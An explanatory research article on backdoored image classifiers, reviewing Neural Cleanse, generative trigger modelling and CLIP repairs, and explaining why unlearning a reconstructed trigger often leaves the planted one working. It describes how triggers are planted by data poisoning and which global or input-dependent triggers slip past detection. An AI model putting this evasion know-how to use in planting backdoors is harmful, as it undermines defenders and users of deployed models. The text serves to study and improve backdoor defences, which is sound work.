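# Why unlearning a reconstructed trigger can leave a model's backdoor working

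## How does unlearning a reconstructed trigger work, and what does it assume?

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input carries a trigger, which is a pattern or alteration the attacker chose. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests do not expose the backdoor. In one common repair, the defender, who has never seen the real trigger, searches the model for a pattern that acts like it. The defender then trains the model further on inputs that carry this pattern but keep their correct labels, until the pattern has no effect. Sometimes the attacker's own trigger still works after this repair.

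The pattern the attacker used to install the backdoor is the planted trigger. The pattern the defender's search returns is the reconstructed trigger. "Unlearning" here means the extra training on correctly labelled inputs that carry a trigger. (Elsewhere in machine learning the word usually refers to removing the influence of particular training data.)

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that most backdoor defences are designed for these classifiers, particularly for backdoors triggered by a fixed pattern.

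### The simplest backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that classifies handwritten digits by pasting a small white square, the trigger, into the bottom right corner of some training images and changing their labels to "4". A model trained on these images along with the unaltered ones learns to recognize digits, but it also learns to associate the square with "4". It classifies a clean 7 as "7" and the same 7 with the square as "4". Here 4 is the target class, the label the attacker wants images with the trigger to receive.

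Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this kind of attack in *BadNets*. They were concerned about people who pay someone else to train a model or who download a trained one. In their digit experiments, the trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in a corner that was always dark in the clean images. They tested the single pixel on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained model, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images did not get the label the attacker wanted. They also backdoored a detector of US traffic signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

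Researchers usually measure a backdoor attack by its attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class when the trigger is added. The ASR is close to 100% when the backdoor works. It is close to zero when the model ignores the trigger, because the model then assigns to the target class only images it would have misclassified anyway.

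### Searching the model for the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced what NIST counts as the first method for reconstructing a trigger. It assumes a defender who has the finished model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power, but not the poisoned training images. The defender may also be unable to discard the model, because a user without the original training data cannot simply train another.

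The search looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to a given class. In a clean model, getting every image classified as a "4" takes a large change, because it has to remove the features that distinguish 7s, 2s and 9s. In a backdoored model whose target class is "4", a few white pixels are enough. The smallest change for the target class can therefore be no larger than the planted trigger, which the attacker has reason to keep small because a large one is easy to notice. For the other classes, the smallest change should be much larger.

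To turn this into a computation, Wang and colleagues write the act of stamping a trigger on an image x as

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The formula applies to each pixel separately. Δ is the pattern, a full-size colour image. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, where m is 1, the pattern replaces it, and values in between mix the two. For the white square, m is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is white. Fractional values let the defender adjust the mask smoothly by gradient descent, which an all-or-nothing mask would not allow.

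For a candidate class y, the search then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x')) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x') is the model's prediction for the stamped image, and ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the model assigns the stamped image to class y. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask. It adds up all the mask values and so roughly counts the pixels that the pattern replaces. The weight λ sets the balance between a pattern that works reliably and one that stays small. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class y. The model's own weights do not change at this point. This kind of search goes by the name of trigger inversion.

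The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so the search runs once for every class. Each run returns a mask and a pattern, even for classes no attacker has targeted, because a large enough alteration can push images into any class. An unusually small mask should reveal the backdoor.

The test for "unusually small" uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. For example, if the median mask size is 64 and the scaled deviation is 13, a class with a mask of size 16 has an index of 48/13, or about 3.7. Wang and colleagues flag any class whose index exceeds 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median.

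For a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours. Because the ranking of the classes settles early, they could stop most runs after about ten iterations and finish only those for the most suspicious classes, plus a random sample for comparison.

They tried the method on six backdoored models. They had backdoored four of these themselves using the BadNets method, with a white square covering roughly 1% of the image as the trigger. Poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data. These four recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two were face recognisers from earlier work on the Trojan Attack, which does not need the training set and designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons. One (Trojan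 Square) has a square as its trigger and the other a watermark of text and a symbol, each covering 7% of the image. The target class had an anomaly index above 3 in all six models, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The search also wrongly flagged 23 classes in the YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square.

### Training the model to ignore what the search found

To unlearn the trigger, Wang and colleagues take a clean sample equal to 10% of the original training data and stamp the reconstructed trigger on 20% of it, leaving all the labels correct. They then fine-tune the model for one epoch, a single pass through the sample. For the traffic-sign model, the sample is about 3,500 images, about 700 of them stamped. For PubFig, they use all the training images because there are only 5,850.

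If the model outputs "4" for a 7 stamped with the pattern, the correct label "7" produces a large loss. Training reduces this loss by weakening whatever connects the pattern to the target class. The unstamped images are included to preserve the model's ordinary accuracy. The defender doesn't have to identify in advance which neurons or weights carry the backdoor.

To test whether this had worked, Wang and colleagues measured the ASR of the planted trigger. A real defender could not do that, but it is the right thing to measure because the attacker will use the planted trigger, not the reconstructed one. For comparison, they also ran one test in which they stamped the planted trigger on the fine-tuning images, as a defender with perfect knowledge would, and another in which they fine-tuned on clean images only. The table gives the ASR of the planted trigger in each case.

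| Model | Before repair | After unlearning the reconstructed trigger | After unlearning the planted trigger | After fine-tuning on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
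| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These results understandably looked convincing. In the four white-square models, fine-tuning on clean images barely weakened the backdoor, so the stamped pattern removed it rather than the extra training. The reconstructed trigger also worked nearly as well as the planted one would have, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it was a good approximation for the purpose. Accuracy fell modestly. The largest drop was in the traffic-sign model, from 96.51% to 92.91%, but fine-tuning on clean images alone took it to 92.02%, so the stamping probably didn't cause the drop. When Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the search still flagged the backdoor in all four models, and unlearning brought the ASR below 4.2%.

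The two Trojan models, though, are weak evidence that unlearning one pattern removes another. Their reconstructed triggers looked quite unlike the planted ones and sat in a different part of the image, but fine-tuning on clean images alone cut the ASR from 99.90% to 10.91% in one model and from 97.60% to zero in the other. These backdoors were so fragile that almost any fine-tuning would have damaged them. The evidence that unlearning carries over between patterns therefore comes mostly from the four models with a small white square, where the search had returned something close to that square, in the same corner. Even among those four, YouTube Face and PubFig kept an ASR of 6% to 7%, which is small but far above chance in a model with 1,283 classes.

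Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, review a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They judge trigger inversion to have been arguably the most successful approach in the programme's detection contests, but describe completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model as an unsolved problem. Newer defences also build on the 2019 method. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, choose the suspect class differently, but then search for a mask and a pattern with essentially the same objective and fine-tune on stamped images with their true labels. Their main change to the unlearning step is to train a small add-on to the weights and leave the original weights frozen.

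### What has to be true for the repair to work

**The search has to flag the attacker's target class.** If it flags nothing, or only the wrong class, the defender never unlearns the backdoor. This is a detection miss, and it doesn't show whether unlearning would have worked. All six models in the table had passed this step. The outlier test assumes that most classes are free of backdoors and that the planted trigger is fairly small. Wang and colleagues found that it breaks down when the trigger is large or when many classes have their own backdoors.

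The basic search also relies on one pattern working on images from every class, but an attacker can build a trigger that affects only certain source classes. Wang and colleagues therefore searched every pair of source and target classes separately. This worked against one such backdoor in a digit model, but it multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Mistakenly flagging a class that has no backdoor matters much less, since unlearning the falsely flagged classes in YouTube Face and Trojan Square reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

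**The planted trigger has to fit the stamping formula.** The formula mixes each pixel with a fixed colour at the same position, using the same mask and pattern for every image. This was a reasonable description of the known attacks in 2019, and Wang and colleagues point out that earlier triggers all fit it. But if a trigger slightly bends the image, each pixel's new colour depends on its neighbours in that particular picture and cannot be produced by a fixed Δ. If the trigger changes from one image to the next, there is no single m and Δ to recover. NIST warns that triggers which depend on the input, or which consist of a meaningful feature of the scene, are difficult for reconstruction methods. Reese and colleagues similarly note that the trigger needs to be consistent and small. When Arazzi and Nocera's search returns a large, diffuse mask, they take it as a sign that the trigger covers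 the whole image, and they fine-tune on clean images instead of unlearning the pattern.

A search can still return a pattern when the planted trigger does not fit the formula, because the formula only limits what the reconstructed trigger can look like. If some patch happens to send the clean images to the target class, the search will return it, and the defender will have a working pattern that is a different kind of trigger from the planted one.

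**The method assumes that unlearning one effective pattern also disables the planted one.** Nothing in the procedure guarantees this. The search looks for any small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to the chosen class, and its objective doesn't include the planted trigger. Fine-tuning then corrects the model's answers on images with the reconstructed trigger. How well this correction carries over to images with the planted trigger depends on how much the two patterns work through the same weights. A white square and a near-copy of it in the same corner plausibly work through mostly the same weights.

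The defender also can't easily tell if they do not. The obvious check after the repair is to stamp the reconstructed trigger on new images and see whether the model classifies them correctly, but a model can pass while the planted trigger remains fully effective. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption even for a defender who knows the planted trigger exactly.

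## Why does the search return a different pattern, and how much does that cost?

The search returns a different pattern partly because it is biased toward small patterns and partly because the model also reacts to many patterns the attacker didn't use. Sometimes the difference barely weakens the defense, but in other cases the planted trigger still works on half of all images after unlearning.

### How different the patterns are

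Wang and colleagues compared the planted and reconstructed triggers in each of their six models. The two were about equally effective as attacks, with an ASR above 97.5% for every reconstructed trigger and above 97.0% for every planted one. This is expected, because the search optimises for a high ASR.

The patterns differed more. The table gives the size of each mask, which is the sum of its values, or roughly a count of pixels.

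| Model | Planted mask | Reconstructed mask | Reconstructed as share of planted | Overlap of backdoor neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.583 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.117 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the layer just before the output by how much more strongly each responds to images with a trigger than to clean images. The top 1% are enough to carry the backdoor, because the attack still works when all the other neurons in the layer output zero. Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% for the planted trigger and again for the reconstructed one. The overlap is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap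 of 0.892 means the lists share about 94% of their neurons, and an overlap of 0.104 means they share about 19%.

The white-square reconstructions are recognisable as the attacker's square, but some pixels are missing and, in the colour models, many others are not white. The Trojan reconstructions are much smaller than the planted triggers, sit elsewhere in the image and mostly use other neurons. In the neurons that matter most for the backdoor, the reconstructed trigger produced about three quarters to nine tenths of the planted trigger's average activation in the white-square models, but slightly less than half in the Trojan models. In Trojan Square, for example, the average activation was 2.14 for clean images, 8.10 with the reconstructed trigger and 17.11 with the planted one.

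Neuron overlap seems to predict the success of unlearning better than mask size does. Among the four white-square models, the ASR left after unlearning rises as the overlap falls, from GTSRB through MNIST and PubFig to YouTube Face. The PubFig and YouTube Face models kept almost the same ASR, even though the PubFig mask covered less than a third of the square and the YouTube Face mask was nearly the right size. Four models with different data and architectures can't establish a rule, but we would expect this order if unlearning carries over from one pattern to another through the neurons they share.

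### Why the search leaves pixels out

The search penalizes every pixel in the mask, so a pixel stays only if removing it would raise the classification loss by more than it would reduce the penalty. Once part of the white square is enough to send nearly every image to the target class, the rest of the square hardly lowers the loss, so the search drops it. Wang and colleagues call these pixels redundant and give this as one of their two reasons why the reconstructed trigger differs from the original.

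Pixels that the search leaves out may still help the attacker. Suppose a trigger has four pixels, and the model simply adds up their effects. Each pixel adds 3 to the score of the target class, and an image changes its label once the trigger adds at least 5. The planted trigger adds 12. The search returns the smallest pattern that works, which is two of the pixels, adding 6. Unlearning then halves the weights of these two. The reconstructed trigger now adds only 3, too little to change the label, so the repair appears to have worked. But the other two pixels of the planted trigger are still at full strength, so it adds 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 + 3 = 9 and still changes the label.

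Reducing the two weights to zero would not help either, because the other two pixels add 6 by themselves. If the defender repeated the search, it would find those two. Halving their weights as well would leave the full trigger at 6, which is still enough. The search would return all four pixels only on the third attempt, when no smaller pattern reaches 5.

Unlearning works better in real networks than this implies. An image classifier usually applies the same filters at every position, so training that weakens its response to some white pixels in a square probably weakens its response to the neighbouring ones too. Training also continues after the label changes back, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. These effects may be why unlearning worked fairly well in PubFig even though the search had missed 70% of the square.

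The search may also fail to find the smallest pattern. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, trace this to the multiplication of mask and pattern in the stamping formula, x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. Changing a pixel's colour Δ affects the stamped image in proportion to m, so where the mask is close to zero, the search gets almost no information about which colour would work. Changing m affects the image in proportion to Δ − x, the difference between the new colour and the old one, so where the new colour is a bad one, raising the mask doesn't help. The search can therefore get stuck in a local optimum, a pattern that no small adjustment improves although a better one exists elsewhere, and where it gets stuck depends on its random starting values. Tao and colleagues suspect that backdoored models have more local optima than clean ones, because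 they have to learn the attacker's rule as well as the ordinary task.

They demonstrated the problem on a clean classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The usual search found a pattern that altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them faintly, and made the classifier label 66% of the plane images as "dog". Their own search, which adjusts the pixel values directly without a mask, found a pattern of 39 pixels that had the same effect on 83% of the images. On two backdoored models from the contests that Reese and colleagues review, their search returned patterns of 86 and 351 pixels, compared with 381 and 616 from the usual search.

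Smaller patterns make the target class easier to spot, because the outlier test flags unusually small ones, but they are not necessarily better for unlearning. In the four-pixel example, the search left half of the trigger untouched because it succeeded in finding the smallest pattern.

### Why other patterns work at all

Wang and colleagues' second reason is that the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour. Hardly any training image contains a near copy of the trigger, so training doesn't stop the model from treating similar patterns as the trigger. The pattern that sets off the backdoor most effectively may then differ slightly from the attacker's. This would explain the coloured pixels in the reconstructions of a white square.

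The Trojan Attack probably lets even more patterns set off the backdoor. It ties the trigger to a few chosen neurons but, according to Wang and colleagues, unavoidably disturbs others too. The search returns the smallest pattern that works.

Besides unlearning, Wang and colleagues tried to repair their models by pruning, which means setting the output of selected neurons to zero. They began with the neurons that react most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and the procedure stops when that trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the ASR of both triggers close to zero and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. In Trojan Square, however, pruning 30% cut the reconstructed trigger's ASR to 10.1% but left the planted trigger's at 87.3%. A defender can test only the reconstructed trigger, and so would have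 thought the repair was nearly complete.

A filter built on the same neurons also worked less well on the Trojan models. It rejects any input that activates the neurons associated with the reconstructed trigger above a set threshold. With the threshold set so that the filter wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of the images with the planted trigger in each white-square model, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

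Unlearning worked much better than pruning in Trojan Square, reducing the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) to 3.7%. One reason is that pruning removes only neurons identified using the reconstructed trigger, and the planted trigger mostly relies on others. Unlearning fine-tunes the model, which can change weights anywhere in the network.

The other reason is that this backdoor was fragile. Fine-tuning on clean images alone had nearly removed it. Wang and colleagues think it depends on a few precisely tuned neurons, which training resets. Pruning involves no training and leaves whatever it doesn't remove unchanged. A fair test of whether unlearning works when the reconstructed pattern differs greatly from the real trigger therefore needs a backdoor that is harder to remove and a search that returns visibly different patterns.

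### Fifty-one triggers, ten reconstructions each

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, came closer to such a test. They used CIFAR-10, with patches of 3×3 black and white pixels as triggers. There are 2⁹ = 512 such patches, or 51 if rotations, mirror images and colour inversions count as the same patch, and they tested all 51. For each one, they took a classifier with 95% accuracy and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on the 50,000 training images, 1% of which carried the patch at a random position and were labelled as the target class. The planted triggers reached an ASR of 92.3% to 99.8%.

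They then reconstructed each trigger ten times from different random starting points and unlearned each reconstruction separately. The search was a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' method that adjusted the colours of a 3×3 patch directly, with no mask and no penalty on size. Nothing in this search removed redundant pixels, so the differences between the planted and reconstructed patches must come from the other cause, the range of patterns that activate the backdoor, and from the random starting points.

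After unlearning, the ASR of the planted trigger ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. Unlearning the planted trigger itself, as an ideal defender would, left an average ASR of 2.4%. For some of the 51 triggers, a single reconstruction worked about as well as any alternative. For others, the result varied widely between runs with the same model and method. A defender who runs the search once cannot tell which kind of run it was.

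These are failures of unlearning rather than detection, because the target class was easy to identify. Patterns that Qiao and colleagues generated for the true target class worked on more than 94.3% of images on average, and those for the other classes worked on fewer than 5.8%. The small share of images they stamped during the repair cannot alone explain the gap, because they used the same 1% when they unlearned the planted trigger. Still, a larger share might well have lowered the worst figure; Wang and colleagues stamped 20%.

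Qiao and colleagues found that the patterns reconstructed in repeated runs on one model formed a continuous region in the space of all 3×3 patches. Many of these patterns had a higher ASR than the planted trigger. The researchers call this region the valid trigger distribution, meaning all the patterns that can set off the backdoor. The planted trigger and a reconstructed trigger are two points in the region. If the region is wide, they may be far apart, and correcting the model's answers around one may do little to correct them around the other.

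The region can also have separate parts. One of the 51 patches was a checkerboard, and the model trained on it reacted to the checkerboard, its inverse (with black and white swapped), and some patterns in between. A plausible reason is that shifting a checkerboard by one pixel turns it into its inverse, except at the edge. A model that has learned to respond to alternating pixels at any position would have trouble distinguishing the two. Unlearning whichever version the search returns may therefore leave the other one working.

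### Unlearning a whole set of patterns

To fix this, Qiao and colleagues reconstruct the whole region and unlearn all of it. They train a generator, a small neural network that turns random numbers into triggers. For their patches, it takes 64 random numbers and returns 27 colour values, one for each colour channel of each patch's nine pixels.

Most image generators learn from examples, such as a collection of photographs. Here there are no examples, because the defender has never seen a working trigger. But the defender can take any pattern x and test how well it works. Let F(x) be the average probability that the backdoored model assigns to the target class when clean images carry x. (The ASR itself would be less suitable, because it counts each image as a success or a failure and gives the training no gradient to follow.) The generator G then learns to minimise

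max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·H

where z is the random input, β is a threshold such as 0.9, and H estimates the entropy of the generator's output, which is a measure of how varied its triggers are. The first term is zero as soon as a trigger reaches the threshold, so the generator gains nothing by making it stronger. The second term rewards it for producing as many different triggers as possible. Together they push the generator to spread out over all the patterns that work at least as well as β.

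The weight on the entropy term, α, can be too low or too high. Without the term, the generator kept producing the same few triggers. When α was 10, its patterns varied so much that many no longer worked. Qiao and colleagues used α = 0.1.

Entropy is hard to calculate directly for outputs with many dimensions. The generator adds no randomness of its own, so any variety in its output must come from the random input. The entropy of the output therefore equals the mutual information between input and output, which is how much one reveals about the other. A second network, trained alongside the generator, estimates the mutual information instead.

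Qiao and colleagues call the method a max-entropy staircase approximator, or MESA. The staircase is a set of generators trained with different thresholds. Every pattern that passes a threshold of 0.9 also passes 0.8 and 0.5, so the sets of patterns are nested like steps, and together they show roughly how well each pattern works. The repair needs only one generator. At each fine-tuning step, the defender draws new triggers from it, stamps them on a small share of the images and keeps the correct labels.

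With a threshold of 0.9, this reduced the planted triggers' ASR to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case, compared with 51.4% for the worst single reconstruction. The four-pixel example suggests why a set of patterns can work when the smallest pattern fails. A generator with no penalty on size would produce patterns of three and four pixels as well as pairs, and these would include the planted trigger.

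Qiao and colleagues picked 0.9 because it gave the best results, which they could see only by testing the planted triggers. A defender cannot do that, but the choice did not matter much. The ASR stayed below 9.1% for every threshold they tried and for a mixture of all the generators. In a smaller test with ten randomly coloured patches on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the ASR averaged about 2%.

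The larger gap between the experiment and a real attack is that the defender knew roughly how big the trigger was. The generator produced 3×3 patches because the attacker had used that size, and it pasted them at random positions, as the attacker had. A real defender would have to guess both. The usual search returns wide masks, which suggests that this is not easy. Qiao and colleagues propose letting the generator learn the transparency of each pixel, so that it could produce triggers of any shape up to a maximum size, but they leave this to future work.

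### Does a more accurate reconstruction give a better repair?

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Isolate Trigger* that researchers have paid too little attention to the accuracy of reconstructed triggers. Their search tries to keep features of the ordinary classes out of the reconstruction, so that the result looks like the planted trigger. In six backdoored models, they measured the average difference per pixel between the two patterns and the ASR of the planted trigger after unlearning. The difference ranged from 0.0026 to 0.2897 and the ASR from 0.04% to 2.60%, and models with a larger difference always had a higher ASR.

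This support is weaker than it looks because the kind of trigger changes along with the accuracy. The two least accurate reconstructions, which also had the two highest remaining ASRs, were of stripes covering the whole image. The other four were of small patches or a coloured square. Stripes could be harder to unlearn for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Unlearning good and bad reconstructions of the same trigger in the same model would separate the two explanations. Even the highest of the six remaining ASRs was low in absolute terms, so the inaccuracy did little harm here.

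However, Sun and colleagues note an earlier finding that unlearning randomly generated images in place of a trigger can bring the ASR below 30% if the defender knows the target class. Some of the effect of unlearning evidently doesn't depend on the images resembling the planted trigger. A fall in ASR from 100% to 25%, say, would therefore not show that the search had found a pattern close to that trigger.

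Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, leave the same question open for text classifiers. They estimate a distribution of possible triggers from training examples that look poisoned, then train the model to give the same output whether or not a trigger is present. They note that a poor estimate may weaken the repair. But they did not also run the method with the true poisoned examples, so we can't tell from their results how much of the remaining error comes from the estimate.

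In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) compare repairs that use the planted trigger with repairs that use a reconstructed one, within the same model. They backdoored and repaired two versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. Their two repair methods differ from unlearning by fine-tuning on correct labels, but both depend on a trigger in much the same way.

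The first repair is gradient ascent, which trains the model to make larger errors on triggered images that carry the attacker's label. The second, called TBAR, first strengthens the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on triggered images with the attacker's label. The defender then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. The table gives the ASR of the planted trigger for a backdoor that uses a small square patch.

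| Repair | Smaller CLIP model | Larger CLIP model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.48% | 99.93% |
| Gradient ascent with the planted trigger | 7.95% | 0.00% |
| Gradient ascent with the reconstructed trigger | 8.30% | 49.32% |
| TBAR with the planted trigger | 0.38% | 0.14% |
| TBAR with the reconstructed trigger | 0.33% | 15.28% |

In the smaller model, using the reconstructed patch instead of the planted one made almost no difference. In the larger one, it raised the remaining ASR from zero to nearly half under gradient ascent, and from 0.14% to 15.28% under TBAR. The mismatch can have an even larger effect when the planted trigger is not a patch. For a backdoor triggered by faint noise over the whole image, gradient ascent on the smaller model left an ASR of 0.01% when it used the planted trigger and 76.40% when it used the reconstructed one. TBAR left 0.90% with the reconstructed trigger.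 The effect of an inaccurate reconstruction thus depends heavily on the repair method, as it did in Trojan Square. Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute TBAR's advantage to moving the weights in one fixed direction, whereas gradient ascent can drift in directions that have little to do with the backdoor.

The low ASRs for gradient ascent may also overstate how well it works. Chapagain and colleagues point out that pushing the model away from the attacker's label raises the scores of all the other classes, including the wrong ones. The model may then assign images with the trigger to a different wrong class, and the ASR does not include those errors.

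TBAR succeeds partly because it keeps going after the reconstructed trigger has stopped working. Abdelraheem and colleagues noticed that the planted trigger's ASR kept falling past that point, so they continue to increase the multiple they subtract, typically for ten more steps, as long as accuracy on clean images stays above a set minimum. Ten steps is only a rule of thumb, and the defender can't measure when the planted trigger stops working. In the larger model, the patch still had an ASR of 15.28% after the extra steps.

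## Which attacks survive in benchmark tests, and which step of the defence failed?

The experiments so far mostly test unlearning in models where the defender has already found the attacker's target class. Benchmarks run the whole defence and usually report only the final ASR. When a backdoor survives, that number does not show whether unlearning failed or never took place.

### Seven attacks against Neural Cleanse

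Researchers often test a new defence on their own choice of models, attacks and settings, which makes results hard to compare. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides shared code and a common procedure. It covers 12 attacks and 16 defences on four datasets and four model architectures, with five poisoning rates, a total of 11,492 combinations.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) used the same code to test Wang and colleagues' method, Neural Cleanse, against seven attacks. They trained an 18-layer classifier, PreAct-ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and allowed the defender 5% clean data. The table gives the ASR of the planted trigger. For comparison, the last column shows neural attention distillation (NAD), which never reconstructs a trigger. NAD fine-tunes the model on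 clean images, using a second, already fine-tuned copy as its teacher.

| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small white patch | 93.79% | 2.01% | 1.96% |
| Trojan | Small patch designed to excite chosen neurons | 99.99% | 2.76% | 5.77% |
| Input-Aware | Small pattern generated for each image | 99.30% | 0.70% | 0.92% |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 99.76% | 99.76% | 47.64% |
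| LF | Smooth, faint pattern over the whole image | 99.06% | 99.06% | 75.47% |
| SSBA | Text hidden across the image, differently in each one | 97.07% | 97.07% | 70.77% |
| WaNet | Slight bending of the whole image | 98.90% | 98.90% | 0.73% |

Neural Cleanse nearly eliminated three of the seven backdoors and had no effect on the other four. The average ASR after the defence was 57.18%, but no individual model had an ASR close to that.

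The two groups differ in the area the trigger covers. Wu and colleagues classify the triggers of BadNets, Trojan and Input-Aware as local and the other four as global. Input-Aware's trigger changes from image to image, but Neural Cleanse still removed it, so that variation matters less here. The outlier test may explain the pattern, because a model that has learned a trigger covering the whole image may not react to any small patch.

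### Four backdoors that the defence never touched

The four high ASRs match those of the undefended models to two decimal places. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so one more or one fewer image classified as the target would change the ASR by 0.011 percentage points, enough to show in the table. Each of the four models therefore assigned the same number of triggered images to the target class before and after the defence. Fine-tuning would almost certainly have changed at least one of these four counts.

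The likely explanation is that Neural Cleanse flagged no class and returned the models unchanged. The documentation for BackdoorBench's *defense.nc* supports this. The program fine-tunes the model only if it classifies one of the reconstructed triggers as a real backdoor trigger. Otherwise it goes straight to measuring the ASR.

If Neural Cleanse had flagged a wrong class, it would have fine-tuned the model against an irrelevant pattern, and the figures would have changed. This is clearest for the WaNet model, where NAD cut the attack success rate from 98.90% to 0.73% without using any information about the trigger. Almost any thorough fine-tuning would therefore probably have damaged that backdoor.

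Wu, Chen and colleagues describe the same behaviour in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, which was written for an earlier version of the benchmark. They repeated their tests with five random seeds and found the detection step of Neural Cleanse very unstable. The ASR fell sharply when this step detected the backdoor and stayed high otherwise. Averaging such runs can be misleading. If three runs ended at 2% and two at 98%, the mean would be about 40%, which would suggest a partial repair that no run produced. Because of this instability, some entries in the table might also change with another seed.

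The three successes are weaker evidence for unlearning than they look, because NAD did about as well on the same models without any reconstructed trigger. By contrast, fine-tuning on clean images barely weakened the backdoor in the white-square models of Wang and colleagues, perhaps because it lasted only one epoch, whereas the benchmark's general setting for defences on CIFAR-10 is 100 epochs. The Neural Cleanse results are therefore little help in judging whether unlearning one pattern disables another, because the defence did no unlearning in four models and the extra training alone might have been enough in the other three.

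### Telling the failures apart

A run of Neural Cleanse can leave the backdoor working for several reasons. It may flag no class, which leaves both the ASR and the accuracy on clean images unchanged. It may flag only a wrong class and unlearn a pattern unrelated to the backdoor. Or it may flag the right class but find a pattern that, once unlearned, still leaves the model responding to the planted trigger. If the run fine-tunes the model at all, researchers can't tell from the final ASR whether it flagged the right class, so they also need to report which classes it flagged.

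When a model has several target classes, one run of the defence can fail in more than one way. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a model with target classes 0, 1 and 2. Neural Cleanse correctly flagged 0 and 2, but it missed 1, wrongly flagged 7 and did not recover the planted triggers for 0 and 2. The attacker could still use the class 1 backdoor even if unlearning worked perfectly for the other classes. The poor reconstructions for classes 0 and 2 don't by themselves show whether unlearning would work there, since it worked on Trojan Square even though the reconstructed pattern was very different from the planted trigger.

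Two more experiments can show which step failed. In one, the researcher gives the defence the true target class, so the result doesn't depend on detection. In the other, the researcher unlearns the planted trigger itself, which shows how well the training works with a perfect reconstruction. If the full defence leaves a high ASR, the two results can be interpreted as follows.

| ASR when the defence knows the target class | ASR after unlearning the planted trigger | Likely cause of the failure |
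|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Detection |
| High | Low | The reconstructed pattern differs too much from the planted one |
| High | High | The training is too weak, even with the right trigger |

Qiao and colleagues' worst 3×3 patch reconstructions belong in the middle row, as does Abdelraheem and colleagues' larger CLIP model under gradient ascent.

For the four survivors in the table, Zhu and colleagues report results only for the full defence, not for each step. Another method they tested, i-BAU, provides indirect evidence about which step failed. It finds small changes that cause errors on many images at once and trains the model to resist them, without first flagging a class. It reduced the ASR to 26.83% for Blended, 11.99% for LF, 2.89% for SSBA and 0.88% for WaNet, so a defender can weaken all four backdoors considerably without knowing the trigger. This fits the view that detection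 was the obstacle, but i-BAU also searches for a different kind of pattern, so it doesn't show what Neural Cleanse would have achieved with the right class.

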